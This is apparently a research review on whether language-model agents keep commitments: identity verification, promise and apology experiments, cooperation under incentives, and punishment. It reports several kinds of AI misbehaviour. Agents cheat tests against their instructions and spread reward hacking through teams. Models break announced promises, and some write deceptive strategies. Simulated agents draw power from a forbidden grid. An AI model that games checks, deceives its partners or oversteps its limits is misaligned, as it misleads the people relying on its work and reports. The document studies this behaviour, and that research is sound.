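A neural network's behavior depends on its weights. A computer can easily check whether two networks have identical weights, even when there are billions of them, and copies of the same AI model may often deal with each other. But two copies can have different instructions from their owners, so an agent that cooperates only with its copies would have to compare the instructions too, and these will rarely match. Identical weights also don't guarantee that the network will follow the rule of cooperating with its copies.

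Proof is harder still, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that proving things about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, but the owner has to let others run the model. Simulation also fails if the model can tell it from a real deal, because the model could then cooperate only in simulations. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about testing AI systems.

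A model could instead write a short program to act for it, and other models could read that program. The lender would then have to judge only the program, provided the program controls the repayment.

### Language models that write and read strategies

Programs used to be poor at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway, which would make it a mimic.

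Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88 percent of the strategies when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84 percent when they scrambled all the names.

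If a model judged constrained and straightforward partners equally well, with 88 percent accuracy, constrained agents would do better than straightforward ones once they made up about 16 percent of the population. That accuracy is far higher than people achieved after half an hour of conversation. However, these strategies came from a public library and weren't written to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Some copies had instructions to maximize their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximize their payoff. Each copy wrote ten programs, and before writing each one after the first, it could read its opponent's previous program.

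The researchers used the resulting payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting colored coins on a grid, agents that only maximized their own payoffs displaced the others. Programs written in the first round inspected their opponents' code the most. Later programs did so much less and relied on the history of play instead. The results are therefore better evidence about reciprocity than about commitment through readable code.

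Glass removed the history and the code. It used nine strategies, each written as a short document in plain language. The strategies were paired, and took turns determining whether to split a sum equally or take all of it. For each decision, Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies' documents and applied the one whose turn it was. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of its 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 78. These are the three highest-scoring strategies and the two lowest.

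| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share with those who would share with you | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with exploiters | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

Conditional strategies did best, although everyone always taking is still an equilibrium. The gain from receiving a share was about five times the loss from giving one, compared with twice at the standard payoffs. When Glass varied this ratio, conditional cooperation prevailed whenever the ratio was above 1.

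The coalition and chivalry strategies both share with cooperators and punish selfishness, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes unconditional cooperators for supporting exploiters, and chivalry punishes anyone who takes from unconditional cooperators. Under strong selection, the coalition's norm took hold and unconditional cooperators died out in about 80 percent of simulated starting populations. In the rest, chivalry survived and protected the unconditional cooperators. A constrained maximizer who refuses to deal with anyone who exploits the innocent could face a similar conflict.

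When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rule. Löb's theorem settles this for FairBots, but here Claude settled it by choosing to share. Claude also made every strategy act as described in its document, so no strategy could deviate from its stated commitment.

### Checking which model is running

Outside such a game, someone has to check which model is running. People usually reach a commercial AI model by name over the internet and see only the text it returns. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the published weights. Providers have a motive to substitute smaller or compressed models, which are cheaper to run.

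Tests can often tell models apart. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy by asking eight questions. But it also cites Cai and colleagues, who found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. A lender could miss an important difference, since a model altered only to default on very large loans might answer all eight questions normally. A provider's routine changes can also alter a model's behavior while its name stays the same.

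Stronger guarantees require the provider's help. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as generating the answer. The paper proposes that the provider instead commit to a record of the model's internal activity, which a checker can sample. This adds at most 2.1 percent to the computation.

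A provider that substitutes another model must then either risk detection or run the advertised model anyway to produce the record. This removes the motive for a provider trying to save money, but does less to stop one that would gain more by breaking an agreement than it would spend running both models.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes verification by an auditor who holds secret test material and checks only what users can see, whereas many other methods need access that commercial services don't provide. Users would have to trust the auditor.

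Even a perfect identity check wouldn't reveal a model's disposition, and training can reward a model for merely appearing trustworthy. Knowing that it is the same model as last month does help reputation work, because it makes the model's record more useful. But the record can't show a lender considering an unusually large loan what the model will do when it has more to gain by defaulting than ever before.

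## Promises, apologies and cheating among language-model agents

A lender who knows which model is running can at least study how that model has treated partners before. Researchers have begun to build such a record by having language models play games known as social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A model that keeps a promise in one of these games may have a constraint that holds even when cheating would benefit it. It may instead have worked out that cheating wouldn't benefit it. Or it may have learned from human text how people talk in its position, in which case its promises and apologies are weak evidence of what it will do next.

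### Apologies and what follows them

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested whether models that apologize go on to cooperate. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each paired only with a copy of themselves. The experimenters told both copies the outcome of the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a short message if it did, and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move. The study covered every possible outcome of the previous round under three sets of payoffs, which produced 8,640 two-agent records. In 480 of them, an agent that apologized could also pay compensation.

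GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral almost always apologized when its partner had exploited it. Where compensation was not available, agents that had exploited their partner and then apologized behaved as follows:

| | Apologizing agent cooperated next | Its partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% |
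| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% |

When Claude had exploited its partner and did not apologize, it cooperated only 41 percent of the time, so its apologies helped predict whether it would cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini acted as their apologies suggested, but they apologized so regularly that there are almost no cases without an apology for comparison. Mistral's moves often didn't match its messages. After both copies had defected, it cooperated 49 percent of the time if it apologized and 94 percent if it didn't. In all 30 trials where its partner had exploited it and neither copy knew of any earlier round, both apologized and then both defected.

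The messages contain similar mismatches. One Mistral agent and one Claude agent each proposed cooperating in the next round and then defected. The Claude agent's partner cooperated. Another Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation, so some mismatches may come from confusion about the options rather than deceit.

In the evolutionary models of guilt, a sacrifice can help separate sincere apologies from fake ones. Here it did so for only some of the language models. The table again covers agents that had exploited their partner.

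| | Paid compensation | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

When Claude apologized without paying, both copies cooperated in 9 of 16 trials, which is more often than when it paid.

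These payments were hardly a sacrifice, since they adjusted the penalties from a round that the experimenters had made up, and the experiment ended after the next move. The models were also apologizing for defections they hadn't chosen. Because the models chose when to apologize, the figures can't show that an apology changed anyone's behavior. Mistral's apologies look most like a learned way of speaking. The follow-through by GPT-5.5 and Gemini could reflect a constraint, but it could equally reflect calculation, because the prompt described a repeated game, in which restoring cooperation can benefit a player.

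*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tried to build something like guilt into agents by giving them simulated hormones, including a "cortisol" level that stood for guilt. Under pressure, the agents still drew power from a forbidden grid. Afterwards they apologized and tried to give some of their power to other agents, which agents without the hormones did not do. Such guilt might help repair a relationship, but Frank's theory requires guilt to prevent the act.

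### Promises before a move

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a series of one-shot games for three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its private choice. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The models departed about 73 percent of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and about 38 percent of the time when it could benefit them at the group's expense. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

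It is doubtful that these announcements were promises, since the experimenters had assigned them and the prompt told each model to maximize its payout. Even a constrained maximizer would abandon some of them. For example, it would not make an announced contribution to a shared pot if everyone else had announced that they would give nothing.

In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Among copies of itself, Claude never did so in a game that rewarded the group according to the lowest effort by any member, but did so 62 percent of the time in a game where one player had to volunteer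 for the rest. Llama's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent. In the games with the most broken promises, agents had already written over 90 percent of the breaches into their private plans.

One of the games shows why broken promises are a poor measure of selfishness. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who orders the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill, but everyone nets 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they broke their word by cooperating.

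This difference put Llama at a disadvantage in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by lying about their orders. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish and rated each other as more trustworthy, although they were still defecting and had not accepted any constraint on what they did.

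Shi and colleagues also told their models to maximize their outcomes and asked separately what each planned to do and what it would say. Those instructions may have encouraged the models to treat announcements as tactics.

Promises sometimes help even though nothing enforces them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Messages raised the rate of mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and made play much steadier. Without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between their options, even in a game where cooperating was always the better choice. The messages may therefore have helped the models settle on a move rather than bound them to an agreement.

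### Do newer models cooperate less?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training models to reason makes them more selfish. In the study, seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so with all seven in one pool, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

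The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) on average, while people in an earlier experiment had contributed 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The prompts did not tell agents to maximize anything, so the reasoning models were not simply following instructions when they contributed little. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 at the lowest and 11.1 at the middle one. Other differences in training may explain much of the gap between the reasoning and conventional models.

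Newer models also defect in one-shot games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on four social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on or off, nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. However, the prompt told every model to maximize its own points, which in a one-shot dilemma means defecting, so the result is weak evidence of what these models would do without that instruction.

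Results from repeated games are more mixed. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners with computer-generated faces. Across three older models and a human comparison group, players cooperated 55 percent of the time when the partner's expressions signaled cooperation and 44 percent when they signaled competition. Newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied more on the partner's moves and reputation. In the last round, some kept cooperating and others systematically defected. A straightforward maximizer would also defect only when no future rounds remained.

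The experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closest to separating unselfishness from calculation. An agent can either take a reward of 0.35 for itself or accept a penalty to reveal a hidden danger to a partner, which lets the team succeed. Success earns the team a reward of 1, and the agent receives a share of it. If the penalty is 0.10, helping leaves the agent better off only when its share is above 0.45.

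GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. It never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when its share was just above it. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the cases where helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent. Both Claude models had correctly answered every question about which choice would leave them better off, so they weren't making arithmetic mistakes.

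The partner in that version was a script that always did its part. When the partner was another live agent, Fable helped in 56 percent of cases when helping was free, 6 percent when it cost 0.15 and none when it cost 0.40. Its willingness to help at a loss therefore did not carry over to a closely related task. Fable also had not agreed to help, so the behavior is closer to kindness than to Gauthier's constraint.

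### Arrangements that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then gave the same models ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Agents could play the same partner repeatedly, or play changing partners whose past moves they could see. They could also hand their decision to a mediator that cooperates only if the others do the same, or sign a contract that pays players according to what they do.

For instance, at the standard payoffs, a contract could require anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields 4, while defecting yields 3 instead of 6. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 3 instead of 0, while defecting yields 2.

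In the table, 0 percent is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection made models with higher payoffs more common.

| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners' history** | 23% | Not tested |
| **Reputation, with partners' history only** | 32% | Not tested |
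| **Repeated play** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

The models' written reasons mostly concerned their own payoffs, and the same models defected when no arrangement was available. They cooperated in response to incentives, which supports Schelling's external devices more than an internal conscience. Reputation worked poorly, which is a problem for anyone who expects it to keep AI agents honest among strangers. In the reputation games, agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet.

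### Paying to punish

A model that accepts a loss to punish unfairness might have a counterpart to the anger that makes human threats credible. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with more than 1,000 people. Each participant saw someone split 30 points with another person and could then give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

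The models punished more often than people and were less deterred by the cost. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models punished heavily at any departure from 15 each, even 16 to 14. Asking participants to report their emotions before deciding increased punishment, and the effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people.

Hirshleifer's argument requires an angry person to be indifferent to the price of retaliation. But this game was anonymous and one-shot, so the punishment could not deter anyone. Asking a model for an emotion may also prompt it to continue the familiar story of an outraged witness. GPT-3.5 punished more as punishing became more expensive, which suggests that it wasn't taking the price into account.

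DeepSeek-V3 behaved very differently in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it could reward as well as punish, and punished about once for every 20 rewards. A readiness to punish that disappears when another option is available would do little to make a threat credible. All four models in *Outraged AI* are also old by now, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Cheating that spreads

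Other agents can also tempt an agent to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking that rule.

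Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Agents working alone also cheated more often when Vaid told them that the system accepts code that passes the tests; 30 of 68 did so.

Part of this looks like a response to incentives, since agents cheated more when they learned that cheating would succeed. When they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. But incentives can't explain all of it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats still cheated. Seeing a cheat may have shown them a method they would not otherwise have tried.

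Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three rounds, 12 percent of agents were cheating when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 percent without warnings. In small teams, however, a warning had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents cheated despite it. Binmore described taxpayers who come to feel like chumps when they see others cheating, and these agents behaved similarly. Even seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14 percent.

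Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. This is the best evidence in these experiments of a constraint that holds under temptation. However, it covers only one kind of task, Vaid did not vary how much Claude stood to gain, and following a user's rule is different from keeping an agreement with another agent. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

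### Selecting agents by payoff

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, selected agents by their earnings in a game where one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice as much. After each generation, the half that earned more survived and advised the newcomers. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. But the models rewrote their strategies in each generation, so these trends could come from the models' own tendencies rather than from selection. A comparison group with randomly chosen survivors would help to separate the two.

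In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write 9,216 strategies as computer programs, half for selfish users and half for users who cared about the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly.

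Group size matters because a contributor gets back less in a larger group. The public goods game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players, so a contributor who gives 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not reward or avoid particular partners.

Tewolde's results fit this pattern. Selection removed cooperative models when they had no protection, but made cooperation nearly universal when agents had contracts, mediators or repeated play. But as in the training experiments, agents could not choose partners based on their dispositions.

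### An experiment to separate the explanations

The lending example suggests a test. A model asks for a loan in its own words, and a different model decides whether to lend. The experimenters vary the gain from defaulting and the chance that a default is discovered independently. Suppose a borrower whose default is discovered loses 10 in future business. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, a model that responds only to incentives should default once the gain exceeds 5. If the chance is 10 percent, it should default once the gain exceeds 1, and if discovery is impossible, it should default for any gain.

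In some trials the lender would offer the loan before the borrower could promise anything. In others, the experimenters would change the wording of the task but not the payoffs. The three explanations then predict different results:

| | Discovery is impossible | The borrower made no promise | The wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constraint** | Still repays | Repays less often | Still repays |
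| **Response to incentives** | Defaults | Repays just as often | Repays just as often |
| **Manner of speaking** | Still promises, but may not repay | Repays just as often | Promises and repayments may both change |

A constraint need not be absolute. Frank accepted that most people with a conscience would still cheat for a large enough gain, and this experiment could find a model's threshold by raising the gain until the model defaults.

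The experimenters would have to vary the gain from cheating while holding the other payoffs fixed. Multiplying every payoff in a one-shot game by the same number leaves the best choice unchanged, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that models' strategies change anyway. Higher stakes favor defectors in a simulated population under selection, but they shift the models' strategies in the opposite direction. The experimenters should check that each model understands the payoffs, as Malenfant did, and compare prompts with and without an instruction to maximize. To test whether apologies affect the partner's next move, they could let models write apologies as usual and then withhold a random half of them before the partner chooses.
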